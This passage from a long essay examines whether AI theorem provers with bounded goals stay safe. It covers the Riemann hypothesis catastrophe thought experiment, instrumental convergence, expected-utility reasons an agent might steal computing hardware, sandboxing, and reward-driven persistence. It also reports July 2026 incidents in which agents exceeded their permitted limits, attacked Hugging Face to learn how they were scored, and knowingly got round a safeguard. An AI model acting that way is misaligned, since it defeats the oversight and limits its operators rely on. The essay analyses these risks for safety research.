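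Independence could affect problems that AI systems are already working on. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and FrontierMath Erdős includes a separate conjecture for each. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the answer may be independent of ZFC. If it is, an agent trying to prove or disprove that the answer is 5 might have neither a proof nor a disproof to find.

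For some conjectures, independence would be informative. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a finite calculation can prove that some even number is a counterexample. So if the conjecture can't be disproved, as independence would imply, it is true. This argument doesn't work for the Collatz conjecture, because a starting number might climb forever without repeating a value, and running the procedure could never establish that it doesn't come back down.

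Mathematicians have sometimes proved that a statement is independent, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. The most famous example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. A proof of independence ends the search just as a solution would. But no method can recognise every statement that lacks a proof. If one could, a prover could run it alongside a search through all possible proofs, and one of the two would eventually show whether the statement has a proof. Church and Turing showed that no method can decide this for every statement.

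People can also adopt a new axiom that settles the question. Turing was open to this. In a letter from around 1940, he imagined different machines that allow different sets of proofs, and thought that choosing a suitable machine would bring provability closer to truth. An agent whose work has to pass Comparator can't do this, because the list of permitted axioms is part of the task, and changing it would make it a different task.

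### Searching up to a fixed length

Setting a maximum number of symbols makes the search for a proof finite. Limiting the number of lines isn't always enough, because a single line can be arbitrarily long. *The Undecidability of k-Provability* (Buss, 1989) showed that for one standard system of logic, no procedure can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines.

A finite search may still take far too long to finish. If a proof takes 20 steps and a prover has 30 options at each step, there are 30²⁰ possible paths, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. At a million paths a second, trying them all would take about 800,000 times the age of the universe.

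Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann in a letter of March 1956 whether a machine could avoid most of this work. *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (Computational Complexity, 2006) reprints the letter in translation. Gödel considered the best possible machine for deciding whether a formula has a proof of n symbols, and asked how fast its worst-case running time must grow with n. He thought it entirely possible that the time grows only in proportion to n or n². Doubling the proof length would then at most quadruple the work, whereas in a search by trial and error every extra symbol multiplies it.

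Such a machine would give mathematicians a natural place to stop. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem". Gödel accepted that a longer proof might still exist, but he argued that no human mathematician could have found it.

*Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (Urquhart, 2010) describes the letter as arguably the first statement of the P versus NP problem, which later became one of the Millennium problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a short piece of evidence, such as a proof, lets a computer quickly check a yes answer. P is the class of those that a computer can also solve quickly, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proved that deciding whether a formula has a proof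 of at most k symbols is NP-complete, so a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists have long expected that no such method exists. OpenAI's announced disproof of the exponential time hypothesis wouldn't by itself change that expectation, because a method can be faster than exponential and still much slower than Gödel's machine.

Even a proof that P equals NP might not help in practice. Calude and Staiger point out that a polynomial-time method can still be useless. If its running time grew as n¹⁰⁰, finding a proof of ten symbols would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

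AI provers reduce this problem by guessing which steps are most likely to work. If a language model narrows the 30 options at each step to the three most promising, the number of paths falls from 3.5 × 10²⁹ to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁹. Checking a million paths a second would then take about an hour. This is a large part of why AI systems can prove theorems that older search programs couldn't.

A failed search rules out a 20-step proof only if the prover tried all 30 options at every step. If it tried only the model's top three, the right option may have been fourth on the list. Suppose there is exactly one proof, and the model includes the right option 90 per cent of the time. The chance that it does so at all 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of cases, the prover could finish its search and miss the proof.

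Real proofs are also longer than 20 steps. The proofs that Aleph found for Putnam problems averaged 924 lines. If each line were a choice among three options, there would be about 10⁴⁴¹ paths. A prover can only sample these, so it never reaches the end of even the narrowed search.

### Deciding when to stop

When a prover stops without finding a proof, it has usually not established whether one exists. Somebody has to decide how much to spend on the search, and the results so far don't suggest an obvious figure. On OEIS Open, Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures solved was still rising at $200 per conjecture, with no clear sign of levelling off. He estimates that the best models would solve about 216 of the 492 conjectures at that price, compared with the 147 that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at $50.

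Each further solution costs more, though. If the share of conjectures solved keeps rising from Claude Opus 4.8's result by ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the budget, raising the limit from $50 to $500 would bring about 49 more solutions at roughly $3,000 each. Raising it again to $5,000 would bring another 49 at roughly $25,000 each. Someone who values a typical OEIS conjecture at $5,000 would find the first increase worthwhile but not the second.

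The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts at one conjecture. Suppose that each attempt costs $300 and has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before starting, the solver considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a run of failures makes high values of p less plausible. Averaging p over the values that remain plausible gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

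∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

The chance that the next attempt succeeds is one half at the start, one third after one failure and one tenth after eight. Another attempt is worth making if this chance, multiplied by the value of the proof, is at least $300. Since each failure lowers the chance, an attempt that isn't worthwhile now won't become so later.

A solver who values the proof at $10,000 should stop after 32 failures, when the next attempt has a 1 in 34 chance of success and an expected value of $294. A solver who values it at $1 million should stop after 3,332 failures. The second solver makes about a hundred times as many attempts, even though both have the same conjecture, the same prover and the same evidence from each failure.

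The starting assumption is too optimistic for an open conjecture, because it gives the first attempt an even chance of success and rules out the possibility that no proof is within reach. Suppose instead that the solver gives that possibility a probability of one half and otherwise reasons as before. The chance of success after n failures becomes 1/(n + 2)², and the stopping points drop from 32 and 3,332 failures to 4 and 56. The solver's initial guess about whether a proof is within reach therefore matters as much as the proof's value in deciding when to stop, and the Lean file contains neither.

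Adamczewski and Bloom's extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to interpret a failure. The model solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, for $363 and $617. Its failures on those two problems gave no sign that they were more tractable than the 56 conjectures it tried at least twice and never solved. By the end of October, twelve more of the benchmark's problems had solutions. Only seven of the conjectures Astra never solved were outside the group of 56, so at least five of the twelve were in it.

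### Raising the budget

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that this matters little, because a budget is easy to impose. Whoever runs the prover sets a limit on money or time, and the software stops at that limit. This works even when people set the limit badly. In the FrontierMath Erdős runs, Astra's failed attempts still ended, although the metering error made them cost nearly twice what the testers intended.

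The objection is that the people who set a budget can keep raising it. Logical Intelligence did so three times on PutnamBench. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of their original run at roughly $20,000 and then let the total grow to more than $220,000, and OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising. All three got more proofs as a result. (People are less likely to publicise an increase that achieved nothing, so these cases probably make raising the budget look wiser than it usually is.)

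There will nearly always be a reason to make more attempts. In the worked example, a failed attempt produces nothing useful, but a real one may produce lemmas that make success look closer. That impression can be false, as when AlphaProof Nexus moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma. A new model is another reason to try again, because an older model's failures are weak evidence of what the new one can do. If attempts became ten times cheaper, the solver who stopped after 32 failures would also have reason to make 300 more.

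Premise 3 is therefore true of a single run with a fixed limit but doubtful for a research project. If a famous conjecture is independent, people could spend as much on it as they were willing to without ever getting a result that gave them reason to stop. OpenAI spent more on Navier–Stokes than the prize would have paid, so it must have valued the proof for other reasons, and nothing in mathematics limits how strong such reasons can be.

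This matters less for AI safety as long as people decide whether to raise the prover's computing budget. A prover that stops at its limit and waits isn't pursuing an endless goal, even if its owners are, and someone can refuse each extension. That protection disappears if the prover can obtain more computing power on its own.

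## Whether a bounded goal limits the means used to reach it

A prover can obtain more computing power on its own only if it can act on something besides the proof. Premise 4 is that the system needs nothing beyond the search for a proof. This is true, since AlphaProof solved Olympiad problems by writing proof steps alone. But an agent that doesn't need a second computer may still be more likely to succeed with one, and the premise is no reason to think it wouldn't try to get one. Writers on AI safety have worried about this for decades, and their standard example involves the Riemann hypothesis.

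### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length work on how to design an AI with good goals, describes an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The request is harmless, and a single proof would complete it. But more computing power would help, so the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", meaning matter arranged for computing, and everyone dies.

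According to the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, the idea may have come from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) describes the worry behind the example, though he doesn't mention the hypothesis. He expected that people would one day tell computers what they wanted and leave programs to work out how to do it. He thought this dangerous, because the more methods people leave open to a servant, the more likely they are to find out too late that it misunderstood them. One of his examples is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. A Lean file with `sorry` in it is an instruction of this kind, since it specifies the result exactly and leaves the method open.

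Yudkowsky considered two ways the catastrophe could happen. In one, the AI has broader goals, such as carrying out people's requests without harming them, but mistakenly pursues the proof without working out how its plan would affect the people who asked for it. Yudkowsky wasn't very worried about this. He thought even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect would flag the plan for more thought, and that an AI intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system would notice the people in it. He also expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to turn up in the laboratory first.

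In the other case, the AI's designers make the proof its only ultimate goal, which Yudkowsky called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People who want a proof want other things too, including someone to hear the answer, and they wouldn't kill six billion people to get it. If designers give the AI the goal without people's reasons for it, they also leave out the limits that came with those reasons. A formal statement leaves out the same reasons and limits, which is part of why the goal is so easy to check.

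In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explained why many different goals could lead to the same behaviour. Resources, better technology and the agent's own survival are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them without valuing them for their own sake. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Some of his examples involve open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi for ever, but he argued that even an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could acquire resources without limit if doing so had no drawback for it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, places the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe in the same category.

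### The premises of the thought experiment

Put together from these texts, the argument runs:

- The agent chooses whatever makes a proof most likely, and nothing else affects its choice.
- More computing hardware makes a proof more likely.
- The agent is able to take the hardware.
- Taking it doesn't raise the chance of failure in some other way, for example by getting the agent switched off.

Therefore the agent takes the hardware, whatever this does to anyone else.

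The conclusion follows without requiring an open-ended goal at any step. The claim about hardware is realistic for open conjectures, because AI systems have solved more of them with larger budgets.

The claim about the agent's abilities is much less realistic at present. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an online reconstruction of the book's central argument, states as a separate premise that the AI has the intelligence and the physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. No current system has both. Bostrom noted that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do so with little effort or faces rivals of similar power.

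Claude helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without turning the solar system into computing hardware. This is weak evidence against the thought experiment, because Alpöge directed parts of the search himself, and nobody has shown that Claude chooses actions by how likely they are to lead to a proof. The result does show that a system can reach this goal without satisfying the thought experiment's premises.

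### Choosing 0.9999 over 0.999

Suppose an agent receives a payoff of 1 if Lean accepts a proof of some conjecture and 0 if it doesn't. The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty, which Yudkowsky also sets out, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and take the action with the highest total. If an action leads to a proof with probability p, its total is

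1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

The agent therefore ranks actions only by their chance of success. If using one computer gives it a 0.999 chance and stealing a million computers gives it a 0.9999 chance, it steals the computers. The gain is only 0.0009, but it decides the choice because the agent gives no weight to the harm to the owners.

An upper limit on the payoff doesn't limit what the agent will do to get it unless the agent can be certain of success. Until the chance of success is exactly 1, an action that raises that chance slightly is still better than one that doesn't.

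But an agent like this would be easy to deter. Suppose the theft carries a risk r that people notice and shut the agent down before it finishes. Its chance of success is then 0.9999 × (1 − r), which is lower than 0.999 once r exceeds about 0.0009. A risk of one in a thousand would be enough to make the agent stay with its one computer.

The same calculation comes out very differently for a hard conjecture. Suppose that one computer gives the agent a 3 per cent chance of success, about the rate GPT-6 Astra achieved on FrontierMath Erdős, and that the stolen machines would give it 50 per cent. Stealing then improves its chances unless the risk of a shutdown is above 94 per cent. An agent that will probably fail by ordinary means, as is true most of the time with open conjectures, has much more to gain from extraordinary ones than the agent in the usual thought experiment. That experiment sounds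 absurd because its agent is fanatical enough to wreck the world for the last thousandth of a chance.

### Doubt about a finished proof

An agent may still have something to gain after it has found a proof, as Bostrom's paperclip example shows. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, count them again, check each against the specification, and then test whether its instruments were working. Each test is worth less than the one before, but if no other action is worth more, the agent keeps testing and keeps acquiring resources for further tests.

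The same could happen with a proof. Suppose the agent's payoff is 1 if its proof is correct. After one check by the kernel, the agent gives this a probability of 0.999 rather than 1, because the kernel might have a bug. If the agent ran an independent checker and repaired any error it revealed, the probability might rise to 0.9999. Another checker might raise it to 0.99999, but it would never reach 1.

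Mathematicians also check important proofs several times, as Andrew Sutherland did with the Riemann hypothesis. They stop because they have other things to do, but an agent with no other goals lacks that reason to stop. It would still stop if each check lowered its payoff even slightly. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.00001, the agent runs two extra checks, which gain 0.0009 and 0.00009, and skips the next, which would gain only 0.000009.

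Making the payoff depend on whether Lean accepts the proof, instead of whether the proof is correct, reduces the agent's doubt. The agent could still wonder whether it had misread Lean's output or saved the wrong file.

Real provers don't get stuck like this, because the software around them ends the run when Lean accepts a proof, whether or not the prover could use more time. If an agent can change that software, though, it can change when the run stops, which affects its chance of success. On Bostrom's account of self-preservation, an agent has a reason to keep running if it still has some chance of improving the result.

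### Costs, deadlines and plans that are good enough

Someone who finds the thought experiment misleading could object that no sensible developer would use such a payoff, since it could also include the cost of the agent's actions. If the proof is worth $1 million, raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth $900, so the agent should refuse any plan that does more than $900 of extra harm.

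Including charges for harm in the agent's payoff works only for harms the developer remembered to include. Suppose the agent has to pay $2,000 to rent extra machines, but the payoff contains no charge for using someone else's machines without permission. Renting leaves the agent $1,100 worse off, while taking the machines leaves it $900 better off. The rental charge was supposed to restrain the agent, but it makes theft the better way to get hardware.

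A deadline removes the incentive to pursue slow plans. If the payoff depends on a proof by five o'clock on Friday, an agent gains nothing from building new computers over the next decade or rebuilding the solar system. It might still break into existing computers, because that could be quick enough to help.

Another approach is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of success has no reason to improve on 0.999. But it also has no reason to reject the plan that uses a million stolen computers, since that plan meets the threshold too. The agent carries out whichever acceptable plan it considers first.

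The threshold also has to suit the problem. If an ordinary attempt at a conjecture succeeds 3 per cent of the time, only extreme plans could meet a threshold of 0.99. A developer could set the threshold at 0.03 instead, but choosing that number would require knowledge nobody has beforehand of how hard the conjecture is.

It is safer to make the goal an attempt, such as spending up to $300 on the conjecture and then handing over whatever is in the file. An agent can be nearly sure of achieving this by ordinary means, however hard the conjecture is. But an agent with only this goal could hand over the file with `sorry` still in it. Any reward for finding a proof again gives the agent some reason to improve its odds of finding one, so the limit on means has to come from somewhere other than the goal.

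A limit on means could come from a rule that excludes certain actions altogether. Yudkowsky's example is a rule never to hide one's actions from one's programmers. He argues that an agent should follow such a rule without exception as long as it is more likely to be wrong than right when it thinks it has found an exception. "Use only this machine" could be a rule of the same kind, and then a better chance of finding a proof, however large the gain, would not justify breaking it. How well this works depends on whether the agent keeps following the rule over a long run.

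### What three kinds of prover can act on

The strongest case for premise 4 depends on which actions are available to an agent, not on the costs and rules that affect its choices. A prover whose only actions are proof steps can't steal a computer, whatever its payoff. Even if it were a perfect maximiser that cared only about the Riemann hypothesis, it could raise its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 only by choosing one proof tactic over another.

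AlphaProof is close to this ideal. The systems that have since solved open conjectures can act on more.

| Design | What it can act on | How it could use extra effort | What prevents effects outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Proof steps in Lean | Trying more proof steps | It has no other actions |
| An agent in a container without network access | Programs and files on one machine | Writing search programs, testing examples, looking for flaws in the container | The container |
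| A general agent with code and a stored copy of the internet | Programs, files, other people's work, often messages to other agents | All of the above, and sharing the work with other agents | The isolation of all the machines involved |

A container is a closed-off part of a computer in which programs can use only the files and resources put there. The agents in FrontierMath Erdős, which have no internet access, work under roughly this kind of restriction. OpenAI's agents for the Navier–Stokes problem resemble the third design. A stored copy of the internet gives an agent information without any direct influence over people. The agent can read a mathematician's paper or a page about renting computers, but it can't write to the mathematician or rent a computer.

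The important difference between AlphaProof and the other two is that AlphaProof has no action that would send an email. An agent that can run code can at least try to open a network connection, and a barrier has to stop it. The agent's limits then depend on how well the barrier is built, because an agent that keeps trying may find any flaw in it.

Even for AlphaProof, the restriction to proof steps depends on software. Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it, which is one reason Comparator compiles submissions in a sandbox. A prover's developers have to make sure that its proof steps can't include such programs. This takes some work, though much less than securing a general agent.

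Using a narrow prover doesn't make the whole project narrow. AlphaProof, for example, relied on people and another model at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But with a narrow prover, people still make the decisions about hardware and money, and they can refuse requests for either.

### Dividing research among services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many services rather than one agent with long-range goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, then deliver the result. Drexler thought this could work even for research, including AI research, because research already consists of many smaller tasks that different people do.

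Theorem proving suits this picture well, and AlphaProof Nexus already divides work this way. When Gemini passed AlphaProof the lemmas for problem 125, AlphaProof didn't need information about their purpose, and the overall proof offered it no benefit.

A person or program still has to decide which lemmas to try next and how many resources to use on them. If a program does this by always choosing whatever makes the final proof most likely, then it is the agent of the thought experiment, even though every service it uses stops on time. In the Navier–Stokes project, people did much of this work. A program in their place could be just as safe, provided that it could call only certain services and couldn't raise its own resource limit. People would have to add those restrictions themselves, though the division into services gives them an obvious place to do so.

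Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, gave a reason to doubt that people would keep such restrictions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he compared AI systems that only supply answers with systems that act. He argued that people are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI act will beat one that waits for a person to approve each step. He also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to calculate, which data to collect and which tools to use will learn more and solve more problems than one that must work with whatever people give it.

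Drexler mainly claims that bounded services can do research, and Gwern that competition favours something else, so both could be right. Results in mathematics so far partly support Gwern. On the OEIS conjectures, Claude Opus 4.8 with a few general tools did much better than AlphaProof Nexus, though it was also a newer model. The simple loops that are replacing specially trained provers succeed in large part because they can try something, see Lean's response and try again.

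But access to a large collection of papers didn't help with those conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra resolved Erdős problems without internet access. The useful tools in these tests were ones an agent can have inside a container. The Navier–Stokes agents had a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with agents that lacked it, so nobody outside the company can say how much it helped.

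AlphaProof also benefits from choosing its own lines of proof and practice problems, but all these choices stay inside Lean. So Gwern's argument that a system improves by choosing what to do is a good reason to let provers choose their own calculations, but a much weaker reason to let them act on the outside world. His argument about competition is harder to answer. A company that wants one agent for mathematics, programming and office work will give it wide access for the programming and office work, and may then use the same agent for mathematics.

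### The incidents of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal use of the model behind the unit distance result after the model acted outside its permitted limits on other tasks. That month, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The two cases show that agents can go beyond their permitted means while working on a limited, assigned task, and that the model that settles a famous conjecture may be the same one that breaks its limits elsewhere. They don't show that a proof task would lead an agent to do this. OpenAI reports no such conduct during the work on the unit distance conjecture, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test of cybersecurity skills. Still, the premise that the general agent in the table can reach things outside its task isn't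 purely hypothetical, although breaking into a website is very far from taking over the world's computers.

The cases also do not show that the agents were maximising a probability. People cut corners to finish a job without calculating anything, and an agent could learn to do the same.

OpenAI links its model's conduct to persistence. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they reached a limit, while this one often kept trying. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and it says that training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, doubts that forgetting was the main problem. He thinks the model was putting its goals above its instructions. OpenAI's own account partly supports him, because in one case the model acknowledged in its written reasoning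 that it was getting round a safeguard, so it can hardly have forgotten the safeguard was there.

The disagreement affects how to enforce rules such as "use only this machine". A reminder should help if the model forgets the rule, but may do very little if the model gives the proof more weight than the rule, in which case the container has to enforce it. OpenAI addressed both possibilities by adding a monitor that watches a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI repeated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The tests and severity judgements are OpenAI's own.

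Proof tasks lack some of the temptations of an ordinary evaluation, where the answers usually exist somewhere and an agent might look for them. No one has the answer to an open conjecture, although, as the Navier–Stokes dispute shows, other mathematicians may have unpublished drafts that would help. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent working in Lean can learn how its proof will be checked without breaking in anywhere, because the kernel and Comparator are public, but it might still look for a bug in them.

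### What a reward for accepted proofs encourages

Reinforcement learning on proofs could itself produce persistence. In the simplest version, a prover gets a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for anything else. Giving up therefore gets the same reward as failing after another ten hours. If more work has even a 1 per cent chance of leading to a proof, the expected reward for continuing is 0.01, compared with 0 for stopping.

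The training has its effect even if the prover doesn't make this calculation. Suppose the prover makes eight attempts at a problem. In seven it stops after ten minutes, and in the eighth it carries on for an hour and finds a proof. Only the eighth attempt gets a reward, so the training makes the prover more likely to do what it did there, including carrying on.

Developers can give a prover a reason to stop by also rewarding an honest report of failure. If a proof earns 1 and saying "I have no proof" earns 0.05, the prover does better to stop once its chance of success falls below 5 per cent. If the reward for stopping is too large, however, the prover may not learn to solve hard problems. Leang and colleagues' prover solves their hardest training problems one time in eight. If stopping earned 0.2, a prover with that success rate would do best to give up on those problems at once, and would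 never learn to solve them.

Persistence in trying proof steps is harmless. The reward becomes a problem for premise 4 when some of the available actions break rules and also lead to proofs, because it depends only on whether the proof is accepted, however the prover got it. Training in an environment like AlphaProof's can't reinforce an escape, because none of the available actions is one. In an environment with a weak barrier, an agent that got past the barrier and returned with a proof would earn the full reward, and training would make it more likely to try again.

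A strict checker also improves a model's conduct. Developers who train a model to write software usually reward it for passing a set of tests, and a program can sometimes pass by handling only the tested cases. The model then learns that faking the result works. Faking a proof that the kernel accepts is much harder, so training on proofs of fixed statements gives a model less practice in cheating on the result than most training does, even if it gives plenty of practice in not giving up.

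We can't tell from the 2026 incidents how strong either effect is. OpenAI says it designed the unit distance model to work by itself for very long periods, but it doesn't say what rewards it used, and training on long tasks of any kind could make a model persistent. The unit distance model was also general-purpose, so its conduct on a proof task depends on everything else OpenAI trained it to do, including work where the checks were easier to fool than Lean's kernel.

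## How mathematicians judge which problems and proofs are worth having

Premise 5 is that people supply the statements. The value of the research depends on which ones they choose. If mathematicians had an exact test for a worthwhile theorem, somebody could program it, and finding a theorem that passed would be a bounded task like finding a proof. Several mathematicians have tried to explain what makes mathematics worthwhile, though none set out to write such a test.

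### Serious theorems and puzzles

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy gave examples of true statements that he thought belonged in a puzzle column. One is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals: 8712 is 4 × 2178, and 9801 is 9 × 1089. Hardy left out the exceptions for palindromes and numbers ending in zero, but a formal statement in Lean would need them. A program can prove the claim by checking all 9,000 four-digit numbers, and little follows from it. Hardy contrasted such facts with Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes and the ancient Greek theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational. He called these theorems serious because of the ideas they connect.

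Hardy thought the ideas in a serious theorem had generality and depth. A general idea appears in many parts of mathematics and helps to prove many kinds of theorems. He explained depth by picturing ideas in layers, each linked to the ones above and below. Ideas in lower layers are deeper and usually harder. For instance, the idea of an irrational number is deeper than that of a whole number.

Generality can't serve as a success condition for a new theorem, because it depends on what other people later do with the ideas. Depth is easier to check, since a program could count the layers of definitions and lemmas beneath a proof, but another proof of the same theorem may be much shallower. Even a leading expert can misjudge how deep a proof has to be. In 1921 Hardy, one of the world's leading experts on prime numbers, doubted that anyone would prove the prime number theorem by elementary means,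 that is, without the calculus of complex numbers. He said that such a proof would force mathematicians to rewrite the theory. Atle Selberg and Erdős found elementary proofs in 1948, and the theory did not have to be rewritten.

### When the method matters more than the theorem

Timothy Gowers's essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000) distinguishes problem solvers from theory builders. Problem solvers, such as Erdős, want to understand mathematics mainly so that they can solve problems, while theory builders, such as the geometer Michael Atiyah, want to solve problems mainly so that they can understand mathematics. Most mathematicians do some of both.

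Formal theorem proving suits problem solvers better than theory builders, because problem solvers start with a statement to prove. A theory builder may start with a feeling that two subjects resemble each other and finish with a definition, which can't be correct or incorrect in the way a proof can. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) explains that a new framework succeeds if it keeps turning up naturally in different areas and other mathematicians adopt it. Nobody can check whether a framework meets this standard when it is first proposed.

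Even a problem solver may care less about a theorem than about its proof. In 1947 Erdős studied how large a group of people can be without containing k who all know one another or k who are all strangers. Suppose there are 100 people, k is 10, and a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, so the chance that a particular ten are all acquainted or all strangers is 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100, so the average number of such groups is 17.3/17.6, or about 0.98. Because this average is below 1, some outcome of the tosses must produce none.

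Hardly anyone needs this fact about 100 people. Gowers argued that the important ideas in Erdős's kind of mathematics are often general principles like the one used here, that a random choice can show something exists. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since applied this principle to a wide range of problems. An AI prover asked only to prove the fact could give a particular arrangement of the 4,950 pairs and a long calculation that rules out every group of ten. Lean would accept that proof too, but nobody would learn from it how to use random choice this way.

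### Understanding as the product

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston objected to measuring progress by the number of theorems. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote (quoted in Collas, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, 2026). He compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

Understanding in Thurston's sense is open-ended. He listed several ways to think about the derivative, a basic idea in calculus, including as the slope of a curve, as a speed, and as what appears when one looks at a graph under a stronger and stronger microscope. All of these fit the same formal definition. Thurston saw no reason for the list to stop, and each new way of thinking may help someone see something that the others don't show.

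In the early 1970s, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than other people could absorb them. Mathematicians began to leave the subject and advised their students to avoid it because they thought he was finishing it. Thurston thought that plenty of interesting questions remained, and that people had left partly because few could follow his write-ups. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas.

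In *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao listed about twenty things that people might mean by good mathematics, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, explaining a subject clearly and having good taste in goals. He saw no obvious way to rank work that did well on some of these and badly on others, and he thought that a field could decline by pursuing one or two of them at the expense of the rest. A program that scored theorems would have to give each quality a weight.

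Tao's main example was Szemerédi's theorem, which Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured in 1936 and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975. The theorem is that any set of whole numbers with positive upper density contains evenly spaced runs of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Hillel Furstenberg soon gave a completely different proof with ideas from dynamical systems, and Gowers later gave another with a form of Fourier analysis. In 2004 Tao and Ben Green drew on all three to prove that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of every length. If Szemerédi's proof had been in Lean, the later two would have added nothing to the kernel's verification of the theorem, although much of the theorem's value came from them.

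None of these accounts provides a test that a program could run on a new theorem. The choice of conjectures therefore rests on somebody's judgement, so it matters who makes it and what they want. This doesn't refute premise 5, because mathematicians can choose good conjectures without formally defining "good", as editors do with papers.

### How people choose problems in practice

In 1900, David Hilbert published the most famous list of mathematical problems, 23 in all, and presented some of them at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. He thought a good problem should be clear, and hard enough to be tempting but not completely out of reach. Some of his problems are exact questions. Part of the seventh is whether 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The last problem, to develop the calculus of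 variations further, is open-ended.

Hilbert was much better at recognising important problems than at predicting which would be hardest. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard him lecture around 1920, recalled that Hilbert hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself. Hilbert thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody there would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental. The proof about 2 to the power √2 came in 1930, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

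The Riemann hypothesis also appeared on the Clay Institute's list of Millennium problems in 2000. Such lists can direct effort for decades, and they set a problem's exact wording as well as its importance. The wording of the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, allowed a solution that uses an outside force. Scientific American describes the problem as solved as written, but perhaps not as many experts imagine it, and expects some of them to consider the force a loophole.

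Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his problems, with larger sums for those he considered harder or more important. For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom chose about one in ten of the 652 problems that were still open. He included many with large prizes and many with none, and left out some with large ones. In Adamczewski and Bloom's paper, he calls the choice personal and expects that every other mathematician interested in Erdős problems would have chosen differently, but he hopes they would all find many of their favourites on his list. He and Erdős can disagree about particular problems and still agree on most of them, which is about as much agreement as one could expect without a formal test.

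Adamczewski describes how Tsoukalas and colleagues collected 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS and had a language model, Gemini, select 500. They prompted it to choose problems that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". They later dropped eight of the 500 for technical reasons. People had proposed the conjectures and the encyclopedia's volunteer editors had approved them, so premise 5 holds in a literal sense. But Gemini chose which ones the agent would attempt, partly by how likely an AI system was to handle them.

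In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which form 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company chose about 4,000 problems to give its model, then published the results it considered significant enough. These figures don't give a success rate, because the model may also have solved problems whose answers OpenAI thought too minor to publish.

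### The Leiden Declaration

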